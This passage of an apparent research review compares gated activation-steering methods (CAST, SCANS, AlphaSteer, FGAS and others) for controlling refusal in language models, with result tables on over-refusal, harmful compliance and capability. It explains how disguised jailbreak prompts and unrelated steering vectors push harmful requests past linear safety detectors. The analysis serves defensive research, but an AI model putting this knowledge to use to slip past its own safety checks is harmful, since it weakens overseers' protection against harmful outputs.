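| Zamba2 7B, Mamba output | 100 | 100 |

Zamba2 is a hybrid of attention and Mamba layers. At its Mamba output, the retrained detector still fired on every benign prompt that was wrapped in a template. A template seems to move the activations there about as far as harmful content does, so a linear probe cannot separate the two. Bosco and Srinivasan accept that this version has no usable detector. In their main results, though, it looks as good as the others. It cut attack success from 31.7% to 5.0%, and it added no over-refusal because the benign prompts in that test had no templates.

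Retraining barely changed attack success on the two transformers, because the detector caught all the attacks both before and after. An operator who tracks only attack success and over-refusal on plain prompts would therefore see no reason to retrain. The drop to zero false triggers may also not extend to unfamiliar templates, since the test prompts were new to the detector but their templates presumably were not.

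### When there is no stock response

The case for steering is stronger where no single message would suit every prompt. A system can cut off a toxic reply, but it cannot use a fixed sentence to finish that reply politely. Compassion also needs more than a fixed message, because a distressed user needs an answer to what they said. Bosco and Srinivasan's comparison covers refusal, where a stock response is easy to write, so it provides little evidence about these other behaviours.

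Even for refusal, the wording matters to users. Zheng, Hu and colleagues had 480 people rate responses to requests that a model might refuse (*Let Them Down Easy!*, 2025). Replies that gave general information without actionable details drew less than half as many negative reactions as flat refusals. A fixed message can be courteous, but it can't give information about a question it wasn't written for, which matters most to a benign user who has set off the detector by mistake.

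Some gated methods produce more than a bare refusal. *SafeSwitch* (2025) uses a probe to decide when to switch the model's final layer to a version that refuses with an explanation. *ALTSTEER* steers strongly towards refusal at the start of an answer, then gradually shifts to steering towards safe alternatives. On one set of harmful prompts, this raised the share of Llama 3.1 8B's replies that both refused and offered an alternative from 12.9% to 79.0%. With CAST, the share was only 9.6%, because most of its refusals were short, standard phrases that a user could hardly tell from a fixed refusal.

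Longer replies can also leak harmful content, which a fixed refusal does not. With *ALTSTEER*, 18.0% of the replies that offered an alternative also leaked something harmful, compared with 8.6% for the unsteered model. Because *ALTSTEER* also produced three times as many replies that offered an alternative, the share of all replies with a leak rose from about 2% to 13%.

Tailored refusals can also be produced without steering. For comparison, the *ALTSTEER* experiments included a program that detected bare refusals and asked the model to rewrite them more helpfully. This did as well as steering on one of four sets of harmful prompts and better on the other three. On one of those three, it reached 89.8%, compared with 79.0% for *ALTSTEER*. It needed an average of 1.6 model calls per prompt, but it would make far fewer extra calls in ordinary traffic, where bare refusals are rare.

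### Whether a push softens mistakes

When the detector flagged a benign prompt, Bosco and Srinivasan's steering was almost as bad for the user as a fixed refusal. The push made the model refuse 94% of these prompts, while a stock message would have replaced the answer to all of them. Supporters of steering can argue that it is gentler because a model under a mild push might still answer, but these results don't support that for the push tested. Bosco and Srinivasan did not test a graded push, which would be weaker for doubtful prompts. Their gate applied the same strength to a prompt with a harm probability of 0.51 as to one with 0.99.

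Grading the push would be difficult on Falcon-Mamba, where pushes weaker than the chosen one did not stop the attacks. It would be easier on Llama 3.1 8B, where a quarter of the chosen strength reduced attack success from 26% to 7%. A push that mild might spare many falsely flagged prompts, but the published results for different strengths don't include over-refusal.

In a side experiment that gives a rough idea of the trade-off, Bosco and Srinivasan steered only one component of Falcon-Mamba's layer outputs, on every prompt and at a range of strengths. At the strongest setting that kept outputs coherent, attack success fell from 100% to 17.5%, while over-refusal rose from 13.3% to 43.3%, about half the over-refusal rate under the standard push. Behind a detector, this version might allow normal answers to more than half of the false triggers but also let more attacks succeed. That fraction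 is probably optimistic, because benign prompts that set off a harm detector are likely easier to push into refusal than typical XSTest prompts.

Sadeghi and Becker's work on factual questions suggests, for a different reason, that steering could be gentler than a fixed refusal. They steered three models towards saying "I don't know". Abstentions rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on wrong answers that the model gave inconsistently when asked again, but by only 2 to 5 points on wrong answers that it kept repeating. A fixed "I don't know" would have replaced all of them. If steering has as little effect on correct answers that the model gives consistently, many of those would survive a false trigger, but the model's most confident errors would also survive a correct one. Adding a probe as a gate protected correct answers. Sadeghi and Becker had required in advance that the gate keep at least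 80% of the gain in abstentions on the inconsistent errors and at least halve abstentions on questions the model would have answered correctly. The gate met both conditions in only one of the three models, Qwen3.5 9B.

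## Steering that reduces refusal: when a false trigger makes the model less safe

So far, steering has added the refusal vector to make models refuse more, and a false trigger has denied a harmless user an answer. An operator whose model refuses too much can subtract the same vector instead. A false trigger can then make the model answer a harmful request, while a miss can leave a harmless request refused.

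| | Gate fires (push towards answering) | Gate stays off |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless request** | Correct firing: over-refusal falls | Miss: the model still refuses if it would have refused unsteered |
| **Harmful request** | False trigger: the model may give a harmful answer | Correct silence: the model is as safe as it was |

Most traffic is harmless, so this gate should fire on most requests, and precision stops being informative. Suppose 1% of requests are harmful, and the gate fires on 95% of the harmless ones and 5% of the harmful ones. Its precision is 99.9%, but steering every request would still give 99%. The false trigger rate, which here means the share of *harmful* requests on which the gate fires, is the better measure. Because a harmful answer usually does more damage than a needless refusal, the gate should fire only when the detector is nearly certain that a request is harmless.

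### How SCANS chooses a direction

*SCANS* (Cao, Yang and Zhao, 2024; presented at AAAI 2025) subtracts the refusal vector when a request looks harmless and adds it when a request looks harmful. It computes the vector as the usual difference between means, from 64 harmful and 64 harmless questions, and applies it to the middle layers (10 to 20 in a 7-billion-parameter model).

The detector has to work on models that over-refuse, which creates a difficulty. When such a model reads "how to kill the lights in my room", its activation at the end of the question may already point towards refusal, so it looks like the activation for a harmful request. Cao and colleagues get around this by looking at how the activation changes when an agreeable opening follows the question:

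1. Append a word such as "Sure" to the request and run the model on the result.
2. At each of the middle and later layers, subtract the activation at the end of the whole text from the activation at the end of the request. Call the difference the transition.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between this transition and the average transition for the 64 harmful questions, then average over the layers to get a score s.
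4. If s is below a threshold T, set σ = −1. Otherwise set σ = +1.

The steered activation is then

h' = h + σαv,

where v is the refusal vector. Since σ is never 0, SCANS has no neutral option. Every request gets the full push in one direction or the other, including arithmetic problems and requests on which the detector is close to undecided.

### Errors that push the wrong way

With an on–off gate, a miss is a mild error because it leaves the model unchanged. SCANS steers in one direction or the other, so neither of its errors leaves the model unchanged. If the detector mistakes a harmful request for a harmless one, the activation becomes h − αv, and the model is less inclined to refuse than it would be without steering. If the detector mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one, the activation becomes h + αv, and over-refusal gets worse. Either error puts the activation 2αv away from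 where a correct decision would have put it.

The effect on harmful requests is easy to write down. Let m be the share that the detector misclassifies, S₊ the refusal rate after a push towards refusal, and S₋ the rate after a push towards answering. If the errors are unrelated to how requests respond to steering,

refusal rate = (1 − m)S₊ + mS₋.

This exceeds the unsteered rate B only if m is less than (S₊ − B)/(S₊ − S₋). Steering can't raise the refusal rate of a model that already refuses every harmful request, so any error makes that model less safe.

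Without steering, Llama 2 7B Chat refused all 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest. The SCANS detector had a recall of 95.0% on the unsafe prompts and a precision of 87.5%, so steering pushed the model towards answering 10 unsafe prompts and refusing about 27 of the 250 safe ones. After steering, the model failed to refuse 13 unsafe prompts and refused 23 safe ones. The similar counts suggest that the detector's classifications largely determined whether the model refused, although the paper does not match classifications to replies prompt by prompt. Cao and colleagues also attribute the drop in refusals of unsafe prompts to classification errors. But the detector missed only 10 unsafe prompts, so at least three of the 13 failures must have a different cause, perhaps refusals in words that the string matcher did not recognise.

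Other detectors would be worse in this role. OpenAI's moderation tool, tuned to avoid false alarms, caught only 43% of the unsafe prompts in the same comparison. Steering that adds refusal would leave the model unchanged on the 114 of 200 prompts the tool missed, but SCANS would push the model towards answering them.

### Over-refusal, harmful compliance and capability

The table gives the main results, with the unsteered value before each arrow and the SCANS value after it. OKTest is a set of 300 safe questions that contain harmful-sounding words. The harmful-compliance column is the share of unsafe XSTest prompts that the model did not refuse, whether or not the reply was useful for causing harm.

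| Model | Over-refusal, XSTest (%) | Over-refusal, OKTest (%) | Harmful compliance, XSTest (%) | MMLU (%) | WikiText perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 58.0 → 9.2 | 53.7 → 0.3 | 0.0 → 6.5 | 47.2 → 40.5 | 7.76 → 9.32 |
| Llama 2 13B | 34.4 → 7.2 | 20.3 → 0.3 | 0.5 → 2.5 | 53.6 → 53.0 | 6.86 → 7.29 |
| Vicuna 7B | 20.8 → 5.6 | 19.0 → 3.0 | 12.0 → 13.0 | 49.9 → 46.8 | 7.34 → 11.53 |
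| Vicuna 13B | 16.8 → 9.2 | 19.3 → 3.3 | 2.0 → 6.5 | 55.8 → 55.0 | 6.37 → 7.07 |

Over-refusal fell sharply, but harmful compliance on XSTest rose on all four models. Steering towards refusal helped where the unsteered model was weaker. On another set of 100 harmful questions, Vicuna 7B refused 76% without steering and 98% with it. On two newer models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, over-refusal and harmful compliance both fell on XSTest. Gemma's over-refusal fell from 19.2% to 10.4% and its harmful compliance from 20.0% to 8.9%.

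Over-refusal remained much higher on harder prompts. On the hard subset of OR-Bench, Llama 2 7B's refusal rate fell from 91.1% to 60.2%. If the detector's classification determines the outcome there too, it misclassified more than half of these prompts as harmful and pushed the model to refuse them.

The lack of a neutral option also causes the capability loss, because SCANS steers every exam question at full strength. Cao and colleagues report an MMLU loss "within 5%" for the 7B models, but this holds only on average, as Llama 2 7B lost 6.7 points and Vicuna 7B lost 3.1. None of the four models would have met the 5% limit on perplexity that Fereidouni and colleagues set for their toxicity gates.

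For Vicuna 7B, the steering strength was 3.5 on XSTest and OKTest, 2.5 on the set of 100 harmful questions and 1.5 on the other sets. An operator doesn't know which test set a user's request belongs to, so no single deployed model would produce all of these results.

### What the threshold does without a neutral option

Cao and colleagues varied the threshold on Llama 2 7B. TruthfulQA supplies ordinary harmless questions here.

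| Threshold T | Over-refusal, XSTest (%) | Refusals, TruthfulQA (%) | Harmful compliance, XSTest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 58.0 | 5.1 | 0.0 |
| 0.80 | 3.6 | 0.1 | 29.0 |
| 0.75 (chosen) | 9.2 | 0.8 | 6.5 |
| 0.70 | 33.2 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| 0.60 | 65.2 | 25.2 | 0.0 |

At a setting of 0.60, a method meant to reduce over-refusal made it worse than it was without steering, and refusals of ordinary questions rose fivefold. A gate that could only subtract the vector or stay off would be very unlikely to do that, because a strict setting would return the model to its original behaviour. At 0.80, the model answered 29% of harmful prompts that it had refused before. The usable range is narrow, and 0.75 appears to have been chosen using the same test sets that supply the headline results.

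A gate with a neutral option could subtract the vector when a prompt scores below 0.70 and otherwise do nothing. By a rough estimate, harmful compliance on XSTest would stay at about 0.5%, because the unsteered model refuses all the unsafe prompts that the gate would leave alone. Judging by the refusals at that threshold, about 83 safe prompts score above 0.70. The unsteered model refuses 58% of safe prompts, so it would refuse about 48 of these, or 19% of the 250 safe prompts. The share could be as high as 33% if the safe prompts that the detector misjudges are the same ones the unsteered model refuses. Over-refusal would be higher than the 9.2% at the chosen setting, but harmful compliance would be about a thirteenth of its level there. For a model like Vicuna 7B, which refuses too little as well as too much, the operator would want to keep the push towards refusal for requests that score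 very high.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) keeps the two-way design and applies it to languages with little training data, such as Khmer and Yoruba. In these languages, three chat models refused only 43.9% of harmful prompts, compared with 87.9% in English and other widely used languages. The gate adds a harmfulness direction to the activation when a classifier labels the prompt harmful and removes it when the classifier labels the prompt harmless.

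Mistakenly removing the refusal direction from a harmful prompt can make the model comply. When Aziz and colleagues removed it from harmful prompts in the widely used languages, refusals fell to nearly zero in Qwen 2.5 7B and below 15% in the other two models. Harmful prompts in the less common languages also got lower harmfulness scores, so a threshold carried over from English would tend to misclassify them as harmless. Aziz and colleagues therefore recalibrated the threshold with up to 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. The refusal rate for harmful prompts exceeded the rate for harmless ones by an average of 54.5 points with their method, 33.6 with CAST and about 34 without steering, so CAST did not widen the gap.

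### Passing the standard tests and failing under pressure

The harmful prompts in the SCANS tests are plain requests. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, by Navita Goyal and Hal Daumé III, shows why that matters. It separates three kinds of specificity, meaning the extent to which steering changes only what it should:

- *General* specificity is preserving fluency and unrelated abilities, which Goyal and Daumé measured with perplexity, MMLU and GSM8K.
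- *Control* specificity is preserving a closely related behaviour, in this case the refusal of harmful requests.
- *Robust* specificity is preserving that related behaviour when the inputs change, for example when someone words a harmful request adversarially.

Goyal and Daumé steered four chat models away from over-refusal with five methods. Four add a vector, which each computes differently. The fifth, partial orthogonalisation, finds a direction for false refusals, removes most of its overlap with the direction for true refusals, and then removes the resulting direction from the activation. None of the five is gated, so each acts on every prompt, harmful or not.

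They trained the methods on 256 examples and set the steering strength to maximise the gap between compliance with harmless and harmful prompts. For the adversarial test, they combined 100 harmful requests with 25 known jailbreak prompts and had a safety classifier score the replies. The table gives results (unsteered → steered) for partial orthogonalisation, the method designed with the most care for safety. Higher is better in every column.

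| Model | Compliance with over-refused prompts (%) | MMLU (%) | Safety, plain harmful prompts (%) | Safety, adversarial prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 → 93 | 55 → 54 | 97 → 94 | 55 → 30 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84 → 91 | 62 → 60 | 88 → 93 | 60 → 48 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68 → 96 | 49 → 51 | 95 → 96 | 92 → 83 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63 → 72 | 29 → 29 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 50 |

On three of the four models, an operator who tested only plain harmful prompts would conclude that steering had made the model slightly *safer*. On adversarial prompts, all four became less safe. The largest loss came from a vector taken from a linear probe's weights. On Llama 3.1 8B it raised compliance with over-refused prompts from 84% to 94%, left MMLU unchanged, and cut safety from 97% to 87% on plain harmful prompts and from 55% to 25% on adversarial ones. (The paper's "12%" gain and "55%" loss for this method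 are these same changes in relative terms.)

Including harmful requests with refusals among the training examples did little to prevent the loss. Steering Llama 3.1 8B with the simple difference between means lowered adversarial safety by 28 points whether or not those examples were included. The pattern also appeared outside jailbreaks, in a second experiment where Goyal and Daumé steered models to rely on supplied text over their own knowledge. Llama's accuracy held up when there was no supplied text, but it dropped from 46% to between 21% and 25% when the text was an irrelevant distraction.

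Their explanation is that adversarial wording moves a harmful request's activation towards the region where harmless requests lie, so steering that reduces refusal of harmless requests also reduces refusal of the harmful one. The evidence is a plot of two principal components, which can hide separation in the other dimensions.

This experiment had no gate, so it can't show whether a gate would fail in the same way. But the explanation suggests that a gate reading activations from the same region may classify a disguised harmful request as harmless and fire, applying steering that reduces refusal to a request it was meant to exclude. Under one type of jailbreak, Bosco and Srinivasan's RWKV-6 detector misclassified every harmful prompt as harmless, though their Falcon-Mamba detector did not.

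Ungated steering can lower refusals of undisguised harmful requests too. *AOR-Bench* (2026) reports this side effect in models that take audio input.

### How a push shifts the detector's score

The vector need not have anything to do with safety. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested two vectors that a developer might add to make a model more useful, one that makes it more compliant and one that makes it answer in JSON. They built both from harmless data and applied them to every input.

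| Model | Refusals of harmless prompts, unsteered → compliance vector (%) | Harmful answers: unsteered (%) | Compliance vector (%) | JSON vector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9 → 6 | 0.0 | 16.0 | 11.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 → 0 | 2.0 | 38.5 | 20.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 18 → 1 | 3.2 | 25.5 | 15.5 |

The harmful answers were replies to 400 plain requests. Llama 3 already refused almost none of these harmless prompts, so the developer would have gained two percentage points of helpfulness and lost 36.5 percentage points of safety. If 1% of 10,000 requests were harmful, the developer would see about 198 fewer needless refusals and 36 or 37 more harmful answers.

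Xiong and colleagues explain part of the effect with a linear detector, one that scores an activation h by its inner product with a list of weights w. After a push αv, the score is

⟨w, h + αv⟩ = ⟨w, h⟩ + α⟨w, v⟩.

The push therefore moves every score by α⟨w, v⟩. If that number is negative and the detector flags high scores as harmful, some harmful requests drop below the threshold. In their plots of activations at layer 30, 60.8% of harmful prompts landed on the harmless side of the boundary under the compliance vector and 58.2% under the JSON vector. They drew that boundary in a two-dimensional t-SNE projection, which keeps near neighbours together but distorts larger distances, so the percentages illustrate the direction of the shift but don't measure the miss rate of a probe that reads the full activation.

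To see how the shift would affect a gate, suppose activations have two coordinates, the detector's weights are w = (1, 0.5), and the detector labels a request harmful when its score exceeds 2. A disguised harmful request has h = (2, 1) and scores 2.5. The compliance vector is v = (−0.5, 0.2) with strength α = 2, so the shift in the score is 2 × (−0.5 + 0.1) = −0.8.

| Request | Score before the push | Score after the push | Label |
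|---|---|---|---|
| Blatantly harmful | 4.0 | 3.2 | Harmful both times |
| Disguised harmful | 2.5 | 1.7 | Harmful, then harmless |
| Alarming but harmless | 2.1 | 1.3 | Harmful, then harmless |
| Ordinary | 0.5 | −0.3 | Harmless both times |

The requests stay in the same order, so the detector's ROC curve would not change. In effect, the threshold has unintentionally risen from 2 to 2.8.

When a gate removes refusal, the shift can also keep the gate firing. Suppose the gate acts at each token, fires when the score is below 2, and reads activations that already contain the push from a lower layer. The disguised request normally scores 2.5, so the gate is off. If one unusual token lowers the score to 1.9, the gate fires. The push then lowers later scores by 0.8, so 2.5 becomes 1.7, and the gate stays on until the underlying score reaches 2.8. Eshraghi and colleagues found the opposite tendency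 in toxicity steering, where each push makes the gate less likely to fire again. Even a short false trigger may matter if it comes early. Xiong and colleagues found that both vectors changed the model's next-token probabilities most in the first few tokens of an answer, which is where refusals usually start.

A gate should therefore read activations before any steering, including steering for unrelated purposes such as formatting. This is an inference from the formula. Xiong and colleagues steered every input and did not test a gate that reads activations after steering.

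A gate that decides once, from the prompt, can easily meet the condition. SCANS computes its score before steering begins, and CAST's gate in Qwen 1.5 1.8B reads a layer below the ones that are steered. A per-token gate can read a layer below the first steered layer. Steering does not directly change the activations there, although they still reflect words that the model generated while steered. If the gate has to read a later layer, the operator can run the model a second time without steering, which takes more compute, or recalibrate the threshold with every vector switched on.

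When the detector reads the same layer where the steering vector is added and the strength is fixed, subtracting α⟨w, v⟩ from the score restores it exactly. This doesn't work for the JSON vector, whose strength varies so that every activation ends up with the same value along the vector's direction. That erases any information about harmfulness along that direction, and changing the threshold can't recover it.

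### Repairing the vector

Some researchers have tried to remove the side effect from the vector itself, which would reduce the need for a gate. Xiong and colleagues added harmful prompts to the data for their compliance vector and report better safety than with the original vector, including under attack, though they call the experiment preliminary. Their result seems to conflict with Goyal and Daumé's finding that similar training examples barely helped.

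*OPIUM* (Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues, 2026) optimises the steering vector directly, searching for one of the same length that reproduces the steered model's later activations on prompts where steering is wanted and the unsteered model's on prompts where it isn't. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a vector meant to make the model accept correction had raised compliance with harmful requests from 28.7% to 45.0%, and the optimised version reduced compliance to below 28.7%. The method still adds the same vector to every input, so any selectivity has to come from how later layers process it.

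The results were mixed when Aravindan and colleagues applied the method to a refusal vector. Compared with no steering, Qwen's full compliance with harmless prompts rose from 56.3% to 61.3%, and its compliance with harmful ones fell from 32.5% to 27.5%. The original refusal vector, however, had cut harmful compliance to 14.1%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the optimised vector kept half of the original vector's safety gain and 57% of its loss on harmless prompts, about what weaker steering might have done. All of the harmful prompts were plain requests, the kind on which Goyal and Daumé's steered models also looked safe.

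## AlphaSteer: selectivity without an on–off switch

*OPIUM* looks for a single vector that does less damage when applied to every input. AlphaSteer instead computes a different steering vector for each input, using a formula meant to give almost nothing on benign prompts and the full refusal vector on harmful ones. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, object that threshold gates are heuristic, and want the mathematics of the intervention to protect benign prompts. CAST, for example, chooses its layer, threshold and comparison direction by grid search, and nothing in the method guarantees that a new benign prompt will fall on the right side of the threshold. *AlphaSteer* appeared at ICLR in 2026, and Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models*, apply the idea to models that take images.

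### Building the push

At each layer to be steered, the method works as follows.

1. Run a large set of benign prompts, record the activation at the last token of each, and make these activations the columns of a matrix B.
2. Compute the eigenvectors of BBᵀ. Each eigenvalue is the sum of the squared components of the benign activations along that eigenvector, so a small one marks a direction that benign prompts hardly use. Keep the eigenvectors with the smallest p% of eigenvalues as the columns of a matrix U.
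3. Form the projection P = UUᵀ. Multiplying an activation h by P keeps only the part of h that lies along those little-used directions.
4. Compute a refusal vector r, the mean activation on harmful prompts that the model refuses minus the mean on harmful prompts that it answers.
5. Collect harmful activations as the columns of a matrix H, and let R contain one copy of r for each. Find the matrix W that minimises

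‖WPH − R‖² + β‖WP‖².

The first term pulls the output for every harmful prompt towards r. The second, with a weight β, keeps the entries of WP small. Linear regression solves this in one step:

W = RHᵀP(PHHᵀP + βP)⁺,

where ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse. The steered activation is then

h' = h + αWPh.

Step 2 does not subtract the mean from the benign activations. If it did, a direction along which every benign activation had the value 5 would count as little used, because the value never varies. Every benign prompt would then get the same unwanted push.

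A matrix's null space is the set of directions it maps to zero. If the benign activations had no component along the columns of U, their push would be zero at any strength. With more benign prompts than coordinates, there is usually no such exact null space, so part of each activation remains after the projection. The average squared length of this remaining part over the benign prompts in B is the sum of the kept eigenvalues divided by the number of prompts. A larger p keeps more directions in which harmful prompts can stand out, but it also keeps more of the benign activations. AlphaSteer therefore also requires choosing p, β, the layers and the strength.

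### A quarter of the refusal vector

In two dimensions, suppose all the benign activations in B lie on the first axis and the one harmful activation is (1, 2). The little-used direction is the second axis, so P turns (x, y) into (0, y). With β = 0, W has to send (0, 2) to r, so at α = 1 steering adds (y/2)r to any activation (x, y). The table compares this with a hard gate that uses the same score, y/2, and fires above 0.5.

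| Request | Activation | AlphaSteer's push | Hard gate's push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary benign | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Borderline benign | (1, 0.5) | 0.25r | 0 |
| Benign, closer to harmful | (1, 1.2) | 0.6r | r |
| Disguised harmful | (1, 0.8) | 0.4r | 0 |
| Harmful | (1, 2) | r | r |
| Benign, of an unfamiliar kind | (1, −0.5) | −0.25r | 0 |

The borderline request gets a quarter of the refusal vector, so the false trigger is weaker but still there. A real activation will rarely score exactly zero. The last row shows an error that an on–off gate cannot make. The negative score pushes the model away from refusal, which would be dangerous if the request were harmful.

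Although the push is graded, the model either answers or refuses. Suppose it refuses once the push reaches 0.5r. At α = 1 it answers both the borderline request and the disguised harmful one. At α = 1.25 it refuses only the disguised request, and at α = 2 it refuses both. The steering strength therefore acts as the threshold, and the operator has to tune it just as carefully.

The formula can also be rewritten as a gate. Every column of R is the same vector r, so the regression can only ever return multiples of r, and

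WPh = (q · h)r

for some list of weights q. In the example, q = (0, 0.5). AlphaSteer is therefore a linear detector, fitted to give 1 on harmful prompts and nearly 0 on benign ones, whose score directly sets the strength of an ordinary refusal vector. It differs from a soft gate like DSAS mainly in having no upper or lower limit. The difference from CAST is larger, since CAST discards everything about the score except which side of the threshold it is on.

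### Benign tests close to the benign data

Sheng and colleagues compared AlphaSteer with CAST and other steering methods on jailbreak attacks and four benign tests: XSTest, AlpacaEval, GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems. CAST's accuracy fell as low as 0% on both maths tests. A gate that fires on nearly every maths question would produce that score, and *ALTSTEER* found that CAST did almost exactly this on Llama 3.1 8B.

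All four benign tests closely resemble data used to define AlphaSteer's benign directions: Alpaca instructions, training problems from MATH, and harmless prompts from Coconot, a collection about when models should and shouldn't comply. Sheng and colleagues don't say how they tuned the baselines, but CAST's original recipe contrasts harmful prompts with Alpaca instructions only, so unless they changed it, the gate's training data included no maths. The zeros show that a threshold gate can fail badly on a subject missing from its training data, but they are weaker evidence that AlphaSteer would do better on a subject missing from its own.

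### AlphaSteer and CAST under shared tuning

*PatchBench* independently compares AlphaSteer with CAST. Canesse and colleagues fitted AlphaSteer's regression and CAST's condition vector on the same harmful prompts, then chose settings on validation prompts that included benign near-misses. Each cell below lists CAST's figure first, then AlphaSteer's.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused (%) | Similar benign prompts not refused (%) | Change in MMLU (points) |
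|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 82.5 / 92.5 | 82.4 / 94.2 | −3.4 / −4.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 67.5 / 73.2 | 91.4 / 95.8 | −1.2 / −10.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.5 / 87.7 | 70.8 / 73.8 | −0.1 / −2.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.5 / 65.8 | 76.8 / 94.8 | −0.5 / −10.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 44.6 / 79.7 | 94.6 / 74.8 | – |

On the four smaller models, AlphaSteer refused more harmful prompts than CAST and spared more of the benign prompts that resembled them. Gentler steering can't explain both improvements. When Canesse and colleagues had a different language model write the variations, AlphaSteer's average on benign prompts barely changed (89.7% to 89.8%), while CAST's fell from 80.3% to 73.9%. In that version, CAST scored slightly higher than AlphaSteer on harmful prompts for Gemma (60.9% against 57.9%).

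The tuning was not fully equal, though. CAST ran at the strength chosen for unconditional steering, which has to be low enough not to disrupt responses to benign prompts. A gate is supposed to allow stronger steering, so CAST might have refused more harmful prompts at a strength tuned for it. AlphaSteer's benign data also included Coconot, whereas CAST's condition vector came from Alpaca alone. Bosco and Srinivasan showed how much hard negatives like those in Coconot can help a detector, and some of AlphaSteer's advantage on near-misses may come from having such examples.

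The order reverses on MMLU, where AlphaSteer lost more than CAST on all four models, and about ten points on two of them. Canesse and colleagues left maths problems out of the benign data, and Alpaca and Coconot contain little that looks like an exam. Some of the harmful prompts, however, included answer choices, as MMLU questions do. A linear map fitted to those prompts could easily have picked up the format. On Llama, AlphaSteer's benign losses came mostly from prompts that shared the structure of a harmful request rather than its vocabulary, which fits this explanation. CAST learned from the same harmful prompts, but it did not steer exam questions that scored below its threshold.

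Results on Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model with 109 billion parameters, do not settle the matter because the two methods sit at different operating points. AlphaSteer refused far more harmful prompts than CAST, but also far more benign ones. Unconditional steering refused 62.5% of the harmful prompts and spared 94.5% of the benign ones. Adding CAST's gate lowered the refusal rate on harmful prompts by 18 percentage points and raised the share of benign prompts spared by only 0.1 points.

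### Toxicity with few examples

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues found that AlphaSteer did worse at reducing toxicity. Under the limits on perplexity and MMLU described earlier, it reduced toxicity to 11.42% on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, 6.89% on Gemma 2 2B and 16.32% on Qwen 2.5 7B. Toxicity was 24% to 49% lower with an ordinary vector and DSAS than with AlphaSteer. On Gemma and the larger Qwen model, AlphaSteer also reduced toxicity less than the same vector applied to every token.

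Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues blame overfitting, because the number of entries in AlphaSteer's matrix grows with the square of the activation's length and their experiments use very little data. That count overstates the problem, since the regression fits only one weight per retained direction, but there are still far more of these weights than the five numbers DSAS's probe uses.

A very small benign sample probably harms the projection more than the regression. If AlphaSteer had the same 32 control sentences as DSAS, as their explanation implies, those sentences span at most 32 of the 3,584 dimensions in Qwen 2.5 7B, and all the remaining directions look unused. Ordinary text that differs from the 32 sentences has components along many of those directions, and the null-space projection does not protect them.

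### A better signal for the threshold

In *Detecting What Queries Seek* (ACL 2026), Luo, Wei and Zhao agree that existing gates are unreliable but keep the threshold. They argue that gates like CAST's read the wrong signal, the residual stream, which mixes information from earlier layers and tokens. As a result, a harmful request in an elaborate disguise can look much like a benign one. Their method, FGAS, instead reads the output of a feed-forward network, the part of each layer that processes each token separately and that many researchers think stores factual knowledge.

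FGAS averages this output over the prompt at one middle layer and reduces it to 96 dimensions. It then measures the result's cosine similarity to the average harmful prompt and to the average benign prompt, and adds the refusal vector only if the first similarity exceeds the second by more than a threshold. This procedure is as heuristic as CAST. Luo and colleagues built the averages from 505 harmful requests and 505 Alpaca instructions, and chose the layer, the number of dimensions and the threshold by F1 score on those two datasets.

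In the table, the defence rate is the share of jailbreak prompts that drew a refusal or a safe reply, averaged over five types of jailbreak. The XSTest score is the share of safe prompts that the model did not fully refuse. The AlpacaEval score is the model's win rate against an old OpenAI model.

| Model | Method | Defence rate (%) | XSTest (%) | AlpacaEval (%) | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
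| Phi-4-mini | Unsteered | 66.4 | 90.0 | 87.5 | 66.5 | 89.3 |
| | CAST | 97.6 | 78.8 | 64.5 | 66.7 | 89.0 |
| | SCANS | 67.6 | 69.6 | 74.5 | 66.5 | 89.3 |
| | FGAS | 97.8 | 86.0 | 83.0 | 66.0 | 89.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Unsteered | 44.0 | 97.2 | 90.5 | 59.1 | 84.7 |
| | CAST | 98.6 | 95.6 | 66.0 | 57.0 | 24.7 |
| | SCANS | 80.6 | 78.4 | 84.0 | 59.1 | 84.7 |
| | FGAS | 97.4 | 96.4 | 86.0 | 58.2 | 84.3 |
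| Qwen3 8B | Unsteered | 44.0 | 95.2 | 95.0 | 74.4 | 91.3 |
| | CAST | 92.2 | 93.6 | 86.0 | 73.3 | 87.0 |
| | SCANS | 59.6 | 42.0 | 91.0 | 74.4 | 91.3 |
| | FGAS | 98.0 | 94.0 | 91.0 | 73.2 | 91.3 |

On Phi-4-mini and Gemma, CAST and FGAS stopped almost the same share of attacks, so their benign scores are comparable. FGAS barely reduced Gemma's arithmetic score, while CAST lowered it by 60 points. FGAS's training data included no maths, so this is a better test of selectivity than AlphaSteer's results on MATH. Results got worse when Luo and colleagues replaced the feed-forward signal with the residual stream and kept the rest of the method the same, so the choice of signal seems to matter.

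However, the baselines are doubtful. Luo and colleagues give detailed settings for FGAS and none for the other methods. CAST lowered Phi-4-mini's AlpacaEval win rate by 23 points, whereas in Lee and colleagues' own tests it raised the refusal rate on everyday instructions by at most 7 points. The published version of SCANS steers every prompt, but here its MMLU and GSM8K scores equal the unsteered ones to the last decimal on all three models, so this version must have left exam questions unsteered.

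Luo and colleagues also criticise null-space steering. They say that the projection depends on known attack patterns and that the defence often weakens against new ones, but they did not test AlphaSteer. AlphaSteer's projection is computed from benign prompts only. Their concern is reasonable for the regression, which does use harmful prompts, because a new kind of jailbreak whose activations have little component along q would be steered only weakly. The same jailbreak could also fall below CAST's or FGAS's threshold. *PatchBench* can't be used to compare the methods on this point, because its harmful variations are mostly paraphrases, translations and misspellings.

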